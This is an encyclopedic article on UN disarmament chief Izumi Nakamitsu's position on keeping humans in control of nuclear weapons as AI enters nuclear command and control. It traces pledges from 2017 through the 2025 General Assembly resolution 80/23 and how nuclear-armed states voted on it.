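# Izumi Nakamitsu on human control over AI in nuclear command and control

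## Nakamitsu's office and the risks of AI in nuclear command and control

Izumi Nakamitsu has been the United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs since 2017. She holds that humans must stay in control of nuclear weapons until states eliminate them, and that states should deal with the risks of bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 covers the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders.

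Born in Tokyo in 1963, Nakamitsu worked in UN refugee, peacekeeping and development posts before Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her to head the Office for Disarmament Affairs. She reports to him. Under the UN bulletin that defines her post, *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2008), she advises the Secretary-General, represents him when required, analyses developments for policymakers and argues publicly for disarmament. Her office organises disarmament meetings and assists states that negotiate. The bulletin does not allow her to bind states or inspect arsenals, so any commitments must come from governments.

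Her office supports the Review Conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the First Committee of the UN General Assembly. The NPT, in force since 1970, aims to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, advance disarmament and promote peaceful nuclear energy. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. At the Review Conferences, normally held every five years, the parties assess the treaty and try to agree an outcome document by consensus, so a single objector can block one. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security. All UN member states sit on it, and the draft resolutions it approves go to the full Assembly, as resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command and control did in 2025.

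### From detection to a launch order

Governments publish little about their NC3 and do not all define the term the same way. Su, Wan and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, while the US definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) by Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Most of the public evidence about AI in NC3 concerns the United States.

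The sequence starts with detection, when satellites and radars pick up a possible launch and software helps to track it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that US early-warning systems already do this with semi-automated technology, while human operators interpret the results. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer, is at an earlier stage. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also describes proposals for software to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or to look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor.

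In the next step, assessment, analysts judge whether the signals amount to an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, contains the most specific public account of AI at this step. The United States uses "classic" AI, meaning software with programmed rules, to merge data from several command centres for early warning. It is probably exploring machine learning, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Three months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3. The two accounts appear to conflict, but they are compatible if Shanahan meant only newer systems that learn, a distinction he does not make.

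In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball wrote that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command and control. Kimball's organisation campaigns for restraint, and his claim describes a trend more than any identified warning system. Peck (2026) described a more specific project in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reporting that the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce the confusion of missile defence. According to a Ukrainian summary of that report, InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), the software should combine radar, satellite and intelligence data and issue alerts with a confidence rating within five seconds of new data arriving. The Pentagon is asking developers for a missile-defence tool. Its output could plausibly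 feed a nuclear warning one day, but this remains conjecture.

The third step is advice to the leader. AI would serve as decision support, meaning software that sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, commander of the US nuclear forces, who told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and would keep it subordinate to human authority. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists generating options for commanders as a possible use, but notes that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular nuclear command task. Such tools are developing quickly outside the nuclear field. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes one,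 though this does not show that nuclear planners have anything similar.

Lin writes that in all known arrangements the national leader or leaders then decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that no serious proposal exists to hand this decision to a computer. The Soviet Union came closest with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once an operator had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, launch authority passed to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own.

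The last step is transmission, in which the order travels down a human chain of command that exists both to get properly authorised orders to the launch crews and to stop any others. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop proposed that AI could help verify identities and signals, and might eventually keep forces operating when an enemy has disrupted communications.

### How AI could raise the risk

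A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real attack. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely indicated incoming US missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. AI brings a particular difficulty because machine learning needs many examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. Su and colleagues add that several studies and war games have found that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can contribute to escalation when they advise on a conflict. Software may also be good at recognising a missile launch but lack the political and military background needed to tell a test from an attack.

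An adversary could cause the error by corrupting the model's training data, known as data poisoning, or by launching a cyberattack on the operating system. Either can skew the model's later output. Shanahan also worries about forged audio or video of political leaders during a crisis, and about tailored disinformation that distorts the indicators on which strategic warning depends.

Such errors would be hard to find. An engineer can trace how a conventional program's written instructions turn input into output. A machine-learning system, Lin explains, stores everything it has learned as a vast set of numbers, and a person who inspects them generally cannot work out the reasons for its output. An analyst who doubts an assessment may therefore have no way to find out what produced it. Where several models feed one another, a small mistake in one can spread through the rest before anyone notices,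 and the official who receives the final briefing may not know that AI shaped it.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. The workshop participants pointed to a considerable literature on people following a machine's instructions despite visible reasons not to. People's skills also fade as they rely on the machine. Shanahan shares the concern but is equally wary of officials dismissing a sound machine assessment on gut instinct, and either mistake could be calamitous in a nuclear crisis.

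All of this depends on how much time leaders have to decide. Some states keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing their missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads explode. That can leave a leader only minutes, or far less if the two sides are neighbours. During the conflict of May 2025, according to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. AI could give leaders more time by processing data sooner, but it could also leave them less, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions and both sides then speed up. The workshop participants raised both possibilities without settling on either.

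Some of the danger lies outside NC3. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the side that loses them may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Better submarine tracking poses a slower threat. Missile submarines deter because an enemy cannot find them all, and a state that loses confidence in their safety has more reason to strike first.

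### The case for using it

The most straightforward argument for AI is that satellites, radars and intelligence services produce more data than analysts can process in a crisis. Software that combines these sources could give a clearer picture sooner, rule out false tracks and expose a faulty sensor. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, returned to an argument they first made in 2024, that AI in the nuclear chain of command presents opportunities as well as risks. Few specialists would dispute this, but they disagree about where the benefits outweigh the dangers. The workshop concluded that AI helps most where the stakes are low, real data exist, success is easy to measure and humans can check the result. Predicting when a missile part will fail meets these conditions, unlike predicting what an adversary's leader will do next.

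In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the launch to a machine gives up the chance to reconsider, which makes the threat more credible, much as a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

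Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and the British public. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia and then about one of several Russian threats against NATO countries that came to its aid. The article reports that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The study itself makes a more cautious claim, that all three samples gave at least some support but the evidence was "somewhat inconsistent". Automated threats also had a drawback for the side making them, since members of the public who read about them became more supportive of military spending than those who read only ambiguous threats. Survey answers are also weak evidence of how a cabinet would act in a war. Schwartz and Horowitz say explicitly that their findings do not mean states should build such systems, but they identify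 an incentive to do so, which works directly against any promise to keep humans in control.

### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented figures to show how warnings combine. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000.

Over 10 million days, attacks occur on 100, and the system detects 99 of them. It also gives about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real, so the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is about 9%. The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber them about ten to one.

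A second sensor with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and, on average, 0.1 false alarms. If both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 99.9%. If only the first does, the chance drops to about 0.1%, so the leader learns a great deal either way.

Suppose instead that the second opinion comes from an AI program that assesses the first sensor's data. If the first alarm was false, whatever caused it is still in the data, so the program will usually repeat the mistake. If the program classifies 99% of the real alarms and 95% of the false ones as attacks, the leader's second warning raises the chance of an attack only from 9% to 9.4%.

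| Evidence before the leader | Chance of a real attack (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| First sensor's alarm | about 9% |
| Alarm, then an AI assessment of the same data | about 9.4% |
| Alarm, then an independent second alarm | about 99.9% |
| Alarm, while an independent second sensor stays silent | about 0.1% |

New evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of how often it appears in real attacks to how often it appears in false alarms. That ratio is 9,900 for the independent sensor (0.99 to 0.0001) but only about 1.04 for the AI program (0.99 to 0.95).

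AI would help if it could filter out the first sensor's false alarms. By the same calculation, a filter that removed nine in ten of them, and no real alarms, would raise the 9% to about 50%. It would need information that distinguishes false alarms from real ones, such as the shape of an object's path, and engineers would have to test it on cases where they know the answer.

The United States uses several independent sensors to determine whether it is under attack, but sensors that report through one computer share that computer's faults. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining every sensor feed would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for an attack, because a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to check evidence outside that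 data to identify the false alarm. Such checks take time. A ground radar, for example, cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so its evidence arrives later than a satellite's.

### What human control has to cover

Human control can mean only that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons, or also that humans oversee the systems that inform and carry out that decision, including early warning. Several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that an action cannot proceed without a human's decision. But Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data or only the final order.

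Lin's test case is a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A human still decides, so there is human control in the narrow sense. Yet the leader has only the information the machine supplied, like the person in the example who holds two warnings from one sensor. Even Dead Hand left the last step to a human, an official in a bunker who had little to go on but a sensor alarm and a dead communications line.

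Specialists have begun to work out what the wide sense would require. Shanahan wants leaders to know what role AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive, and wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This should extend to conventional and intelligence systems outside NC3, because their output reaches the same leaders. SIPRI's researchers call for nuclear-armed states to identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and to back the principle with testing and safety standards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) urges every nuclear-armed state to hold independent reviews of how its systems could fail, and to include AI in those reviews. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for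 security agreements that turn the broad political principle into operational safeguards.

Some remedies have little to do with software. If a leader has only minutes to decide, a state can change the policy that creates the deadline. Missiles in fixed silos are the main reason to launch on warning, because an attack could destroy them before they are launched. A state without them would have less need to act on an unconfirmed alarm. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments compare AI with such alternatives before adopting it, but participants in its workshop knew of no agreed US method for doing so.

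Lin doubts that states can go much further by treaty. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing its code, which a determined state could disguise. On this view, each state will have to restrain itself. The narrow promise is much easier to make, which may help explain why governments have preferred it, but it is no easier to verify.

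Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the principle for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that, in closed meetings, these officials have warned that a rule about human control may legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nakamitsu's formula partly addresses this concern, because it makes human control an interim rule for as long as the weapons exist and keeps elimination as the goal.

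## From her appointment to the Pact for the Future, 2017 to 2024

In her first years in office, Nakamitsu treated nuclear weapons and new technology as separate problems. When she called for human control, she meant control over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. By 2019 she was warning that AI could mislead nuclear early-warning systems. In 2022, three governments made the first joint pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

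### From new technology to nuclear command

Nakamitsu took office in May 2017. That October she gave a speech in Moscow, *Address to Non-proliferation Studies students* (2017), which covered conventional arms, nuclear weapons and "frontier issues" in turn. She warned that nuclear weapons stood on high alert, ready for launch within minutes, but mentioned AI only in the last part, as an "enabling" technology alongside information technology. She worried that nobody clearly understood the combined effect of such innovations, and that their use was moving much faster than diplomacy.

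Nakamitsu's earliest published statement linking AI and nuclear weapons appears to be her op-ed *Making sure AI is harnessed for good*, dated 18 April 2018. She wrote that militaries could use AI in command and control structures for every domain of warfare, "and possibly even in nuclear arsenals". The dangers she listed included accidents, miscalculation, uncontrolled escalation, unclear accountability and hacking by outsiders. Specialists now raise most of these points about nuclear command, but Nakamitsu was writing about military AI in general and mentioned nuclear arsenals only in that one phrase. She also admitted that she had not been "well-versed in the nuances of AI" when she began the job.

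A month later, on 24 May 2018, Guterres launched his disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future*, in Geneva. Bauer's *The UN Secretary-General’s launch of a new disarmament agenda* describes its three priorities: eliminating weapons of mass destruction, reducing the harm from conventional weapons and addressing new military technologies. Nuclear weapons came under the first priority and AI under the third. In his launch speech, published by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, Guterres warned that AI and autonomous systems were "enabling new weapons that challenge existing laws and conventions". The agenda has a section on keeping humans in control of weapons and AI. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, quoted his demand that humans "remain in control of the use of force at all times". Taken literally, this covers a nuclear launch, but he made the demand in a passage about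 autonomous weapons.

Nakamitsu continued to treat nuclear weapons and AI separately for the rest of the year. In *Disarmament in a Changing Global Setting* (2018), delivered in Tel Aviv on 2 July, she asked the nuclear-weapon states to lower the readiness of their forces, and discussed technology separately without naming AI. On 17 October, again without naming AI, she told the First Committee that scientific developments "may enable new types of strategic weapons with potentially destabilizing effects", according to the United Nations record of its 10th meeting (2018). In a December interview, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security* (2019), she saw "an emerging consensus" on human control over the use of force, but she was describing negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons.

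On 15 March 2019, in Berlin, Nakamitsu (2019) argued in *Countering Challenges Affecting Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* that military AI was bound to speed up decisions in a conflict and make escalation harder to control. She complained that officials were examining each technology "in silos", without considering how they might work together. She did not apply the argument to nuclear command.

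In her keynote to a SIPRI conference in Stockholm, *The Role of Emerging Technologies in Military Conflicts* (2019), Nakamitsu said she was "particularly worried" that technologies in combination could "lower the barriers to the use of a nuclear weapon". Her office's list, UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2019)*, dates the speech to 3 October. One of her examples was a cyberattack that disables an enemy's nuclear command before the enemy can launch. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to fire first, while it still can. She also cited experts' warnings about data poisoning and about AI forgeries that could deceive early-warning or command systems.

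Only human control in the wide sense would address these dangers, but Nakamitsu did not ask for human control over nuclear decisions in that speech. She proposed more transparency, discussions that included industry and academia, and a new vision for arms control that would take account of technology. When she spoke of humans staying in control, she again meant autonomous weapons. In August 2020, in Der Spiegel's *75 Years after Hiroshima*, she named AI and autonomy among the changes in the security environment around nuclear weapons, and again called for a new vision.

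### The first national pledges

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed the narrow pledge before any of the three governments made it. In January 2021 it recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It also wanted Washington to hold separate discussions with Russia and China about the effect of AI on crises. In June 2022 the British government promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording reserves the decision for humans and explicitly allows for AI elsewhere.

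France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in a joint working paper for the NPT Review Conference of August 2022, committing to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes this a pledge in the wide sense, since early warning informs a leader's decision. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, point to a second commitment in the same paper, to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. That clause does not mention AI, but it bears on the fear that faster machines will leave leaders less time to decide.

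The pledge is weak on the word "critical", because the three governments did not list which actions they meant. Each can decide for itself whether software that filters missile tracks is critical or merely helpful. The conference ended without consensus, so the commitment remained a promise by three of the five nuclear-weapon states.

In October 2022 the Biden administration repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. The review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This is again the wide sense, and the Trump administration restated the pledge in similar terms in May 2026. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition fits a launch order well enough, but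 an early-warning program selects no targets, so the definition gives little idea of what a human working alongside it must do.

The United States then tried to win wider support, with less success. In February 2023 it published a preliminary political declaration on military AI that contained the same nuclear language. Su and colleagues recount that this language was removed before the international launch in November because consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the version without the nuclear language. The allies' hesitation suggests that the difficulty went beyond rivalry with China and Russia.

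Some specialists already thought a pledge to keep humans involved was too weak. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), a study of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states for the European Leadership Network, Saltini proposed that those states agree to a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models. The pledges of 2022 would allow almost any software in nuclear systems as long as humans remained involved, but a moratorium would keep some out regardless of human supervision.

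### The Secretary-General takes up the question

The three governments addressed human control over AI in nuclear command and control before the UN's own documents did. In July 2023 Guterres published *A New Agenda for Peace*, his proposals on peace and security for the 2024 Summit of the Future. In the section on nuclear weapons, he asked the states that have them to commit never to use them, pending their elimination, and to take steps against mistakes and miscalculation, but he did not mention AI. In the section on AI, he called for rules on its military use and suggested a new global body to reduce the risks, without mentioning nuclear weapons. He was firmest about human control in a third section, where he called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight.

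Nakamitsu made the same separation on 1 April 2024, when she opened the session of the UN Disarmament Commission, which debates disarmament and makes recommendations. *Warning Quantitative Arms Race Appears Imminent* (2024), the UN's press summary, quotes her as saying that the risk of nuclear use was "higher now than any time since the height of the cold war". She then turned to technology and suggested that the Commission look for gaps in the international discussions on military AI and armed drones. The summary records no link between the two subjects, perhaps partly because the Commission's agenda gave nuclear disarmament and emerging technologies separate working groups. AI in nuclear command falls under both, so each group could easily leave it to the other.

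Outside the UN, governments were already arguing about the link between AI and nuclear weapons. On 2 May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to match declarations by the United States, France and Britain that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons (The Japan Times, 2024). His request was narrower than the American pledge because it did not mention the actions that inform that decision.

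Guterres took a similar position on 7 June 2024, in a video message to the Arms Control Association's annual meeting. He said that until nuclear weapons are eliminated, all countries must agree that humans, "not machines or algorithms", make any decision to use them. He and Nakamitsu had long applied the same principle to autonomous weapons. Like her later position, his rule is meant to apply until nuclear weapons are eliminated, but it uses human control in the narrow sense and does not cover the forged signals and poisoned data that she had described in Stockholm five years earlier.

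### The Pact for the Future

States had an opportunity to accept the formula at the Summit of the Future, where UN members adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024. The Pact is a non-binding political agreement. In the part on nuclear weapons, states recommitted to the goal of total elimination and pledged to take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war. In the part on new technology, they agreed to keep assessing the risks and possible opportunities of military AI and to move ahead urgently with the talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

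The Pact contains no commitment on AI in nuclear command and control. States accepted that military AI needs watching and that nuclear war must not happen, but they addressed the two separately, much as Guterres did in his 2023 proposals. The Pact is also not among the initiatives on AI in nuclear weapons that Su and colleagues described in March 2025. Its undertaking to prevent nuclear war is broad enough to cover a machine's false alarm, and a diplomat could cite it in support of a rule on human control. However, a government could automate its early warning without breaking the Pact's explicit terms.

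Guterres also wanted the Pact to help states agree on concrete reforms of the UN's disarmament bodies. He told the Security Council this in March 2024, in remarks that the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune published as *We need disarmament now* (2024), and called the deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament "shameful". In the Pact, states asked the Secretary-General to keep informing them about new technologies through his regular report on science and disarmament, which Nakamitsu's office prepares. She could therefore use the report to raise the nuclear question again, although she had no power to settle it.

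At a meeting within days of the summit, General Assembly President Philémon Yang made the connection that states had left out. Global Issues' *Governments urged to ‘stop gambling with humanity’s future’ and eliminate nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that he spoke of a "growing nexus" between nuclear weapons and technologies such as AI, and said these technologies were "multiplying the danger of a nuclear catastrophe".

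### Seoul, Lima and resolution 79/239

Two weeks before the Pact's adoption, a smaller group of states had accepted more than it required. On 9 and 10 September 2024 South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of meetings on military AI outside the UN. Its non-binding Blueprint for Action repeats the nuclear wording of the 2022 working paper, including its reference to actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision, so it uses human control in the wide sense. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, among them France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan. Pakistan's support mattered because the country is outside the NPT and had no part in the earlier pledge.

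China attended but did not endorse the Blueprint, though it had been willing to sign a text at the first summit, in February 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* describes that text as a broad statement on military AI and reports that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

In Lima in November 2024, two months after Seoul, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording uses human control in the narrow sense, so a state with a fully automated warning chain would still comply if a human gave the order. The contrast with Seoul suggests that China objected less to requiring a human decision than to making a promise about everything that leads up to it, but other features of the Blueprint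 may have put it off.

The Lima statement was weaker than US policy. Its value lay in China's participation, since China had not previously matched the Western declarations. Su and colleagues consider that it affirms China's position, but in March 2025 they found it unclear how the two governments would put it into practice, especially after the change of administration in Washington. The US Congress adopted another version in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, under which the use of AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". That clause covers the steps from the president's decision to the launch, but not the warning that comes before the decision.

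The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, on 24 December 2024. Su and colleagues group it with initiatives on military AI in general. It calls for compliance with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, and for discussions that include companies and researchers as well as governments. It sets no rule on human control, in either sense, over nuclear decisions. The Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command directly a year later, in resolution 80/23.

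Two nuclear-armed states nevertheless used their replies to resolution 79/239 to explain what they would accept. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan supported "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. Russia called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint, but opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. Russia also objected to terms such as "predictability" and "explainability", which engineers would need to test whether the people in charge of a system understand its output.

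## 2025: her call to use every forum, and the General Assembly vote

In March 2025 Nakamitsu addressed the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In April she addressed the preparatory committee for the NPT's 2026 Review Conference. Working paper 35 of that committee stated that nuclear decisions must stay with humans, so the NPT parties had this principle to consider a year before the conference. In October she called on states to take up AI and nuclear weapons in "every available forum". About two weeks later the First Committee approved the text that became resolution 80/23, with no nuclear-armed state voting in favour.

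### Two speeches in October

Guterres had restated the principle shortly before, telling the Security Council on 24 September that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted him as saying that any decision on nuclear use "must rest with humans — not machines", which is human control in the narrow sense.

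On 9 October, Nakamitsu spoke in New York at an event on a declaration by Nobel laureates about preventing nuclear war. In her *Keynote remarks at “Nobel Laureates and the Prevention of Nuclear War” Event* (2025), she said the world was at "a nuclear tipping point" and proposed four steps. First, states should strengthen the NPT, starting with the commitments they have already made. Second, the United States and Russia should keep the limits of New START, the last treaty capping their strategic arsenals, and negotiate a successor. Third, all states should urgently pursue measures to reduce the risk of nuclear use, such as launch notifications, reliable crisis communications and talks on no-first-use policies. Fourth, states should address the dangers that arise when emerging technologies are combined with nuclear weapons.

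Nakamitsu gave several examples of what risk reduction could involve, but on technology she offered only the Secretary-General's call that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "humans must always be in control of nuclear weapons". She did not name AI. This step came last in her list, which is weak evidence of her priorities, but it contained nothing for diplomats to negotiate. Some of her risk-reduction measures would help with AI, though she did not make this connection. For example, if a state announces a missile test in advance and the other side's software mistakes it for an attack, analysts there have the evidence they need from outside their own sensors.

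A week later she was much more specific. She spoke at the launch of the first report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a Dutch-backed group of military practitioners, lawyers, ethicists and disarmament experts. In her *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025), she said the commissioners wanted to keep AI out of nuclear decision-making and wanted a binding instrument to keep the decision to authorise nuclear use in human hands.

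Nakamitsu "took particular note" of the proposed binding instrument. In UN usage, taking note of something signals neither approval nor disapproval. She was warmer about another of the Commission's recommendations, for a permanent and inclusive dialogue on military AI, which she called "especially welcome". She urged states to consider which of the recommendations they could take forward at the UN. The instrument was among them, but she did not ask states to negotiate it.

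Nakamitsu again attributed to Guterres the rule that until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "they must remain under the control of humans". Her wording applies to the weapons and not only to the decision to use them, so it is looser than what he had told the Security Council. It could cover early warning, but she did not say that it does.

Nakamitsu asked states to use every forum, including the General Assembly and the NPT review process, to address the "alarming potential convergence" of AI with nuclear weapons. She also said it was vital that officials who work on AI and officials who work on nuclear weapons both understand the risks where their subjects meet. In Berlin in 2019 she had complained that officials examined each technology in isolation, and she now applied that point to nuclear command, which she had not done then.

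She also summarised the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI. Guterres, too, recommended a permanent dialogue. He urged states to fully meet their obligations under disarmament agreements, to assess systematically how AI will affect those agreements, and to look closely at the increasingly blurred line between civilian and military AI. The assessment would cover nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. For the NPT, which dates from 1968, this would mean asking whether any of its provisions apply to software in a warning system. Mozambique made a similar point in the First Committee that month. The *First Committee Monitor*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, quoted Mozambique's delegate as saying that most safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare". It also reported that more delegations than ever were worried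 about AI in nuclear command.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico, not Nakamitsu, started the initiative in the General Assembly. It had been consulting other governments on a draft since July, and the UN General Assembly record of that draft is dated 16 October, the day of her second speech. The original sponsors were Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, all parties to the TPNW. Ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, added their names, and none of the sixteen sponsors has nuclear weapons.

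The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Despite the strong verb, the resolution is not binding.

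In the second paragraph the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this control, put it into practice and make clear that no system will initiate a decision on nuclear use by itself. It also asks them to tell relevant forums what they have done, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would develop in the UN's disarmament bodies, at meetings of treaty parties and in regional forums. The fourth puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

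The Assembly's demand goes well beyond Nakamitsu's formula. She left open whether human control means control over only the final order, whereas the Assembly applied it more widely, to systems that include early warning. The Assembly also asked for published doctrines that other governments could question, while Nakamitsu had asked states to support a principle. Its demand is broader, too, than the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which covers only actions "critical" to informing and executing a decision.

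Nakamitsu's call and the General Assembly resolution cover nearly the same forums. She named the General Assembly and the NPT process, and the resolution's third and fourth paragraphs provide for both.

Her wording is broader than the resolution's in one respect. The resolution deals only with command systems, while a rule about nuclear weapons would also cover the weapon itself, for example a nuclear-armed drone that steers its own course after launch. After Egypt voted in favour, its delegate asked for attention to AI across the "entire lifecycle of nuclear weapons", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

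The Assembly did not define control or oversight in the resolution, and it set no deadline for the doctrines. It addressed the second paragraph to "nuclear-weapon States", a term that in NPT usage covers only five countries, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the request does not apply to them. The Global Commission's instrument, unlike the resolution, would bind its parties, but it would be narrower, covering only the decision to authorise use.

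### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Burundi and six nuclear-armed states voted against it both times, and the Central African Republic joined them in December.

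The committee also voted separately on the preambular paragraph warning that technical flaws in AI could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use, and on the paragraph returning the subject to the agenda in 2026. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted.

| State | Whole text | Warning about technical flaws | Return to the agenda in 2026 |
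|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Abstained | In favour | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against |

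All nine voted the same way on the whole text in December.

The 29 NATO members other than France, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained in the committee. They included the Netherlands, whose government Nakamitsu had congratulated two weeks earlier on a report that called for a binding treaty on the same subject. Among other countries that rely on American nuclear protection, Japan and South Korea abstained, but Australia voted in favour. Although they abstained, Belgium, Canada and Japan voted to put the subject on the next agenda.

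### The objections and the answers to them

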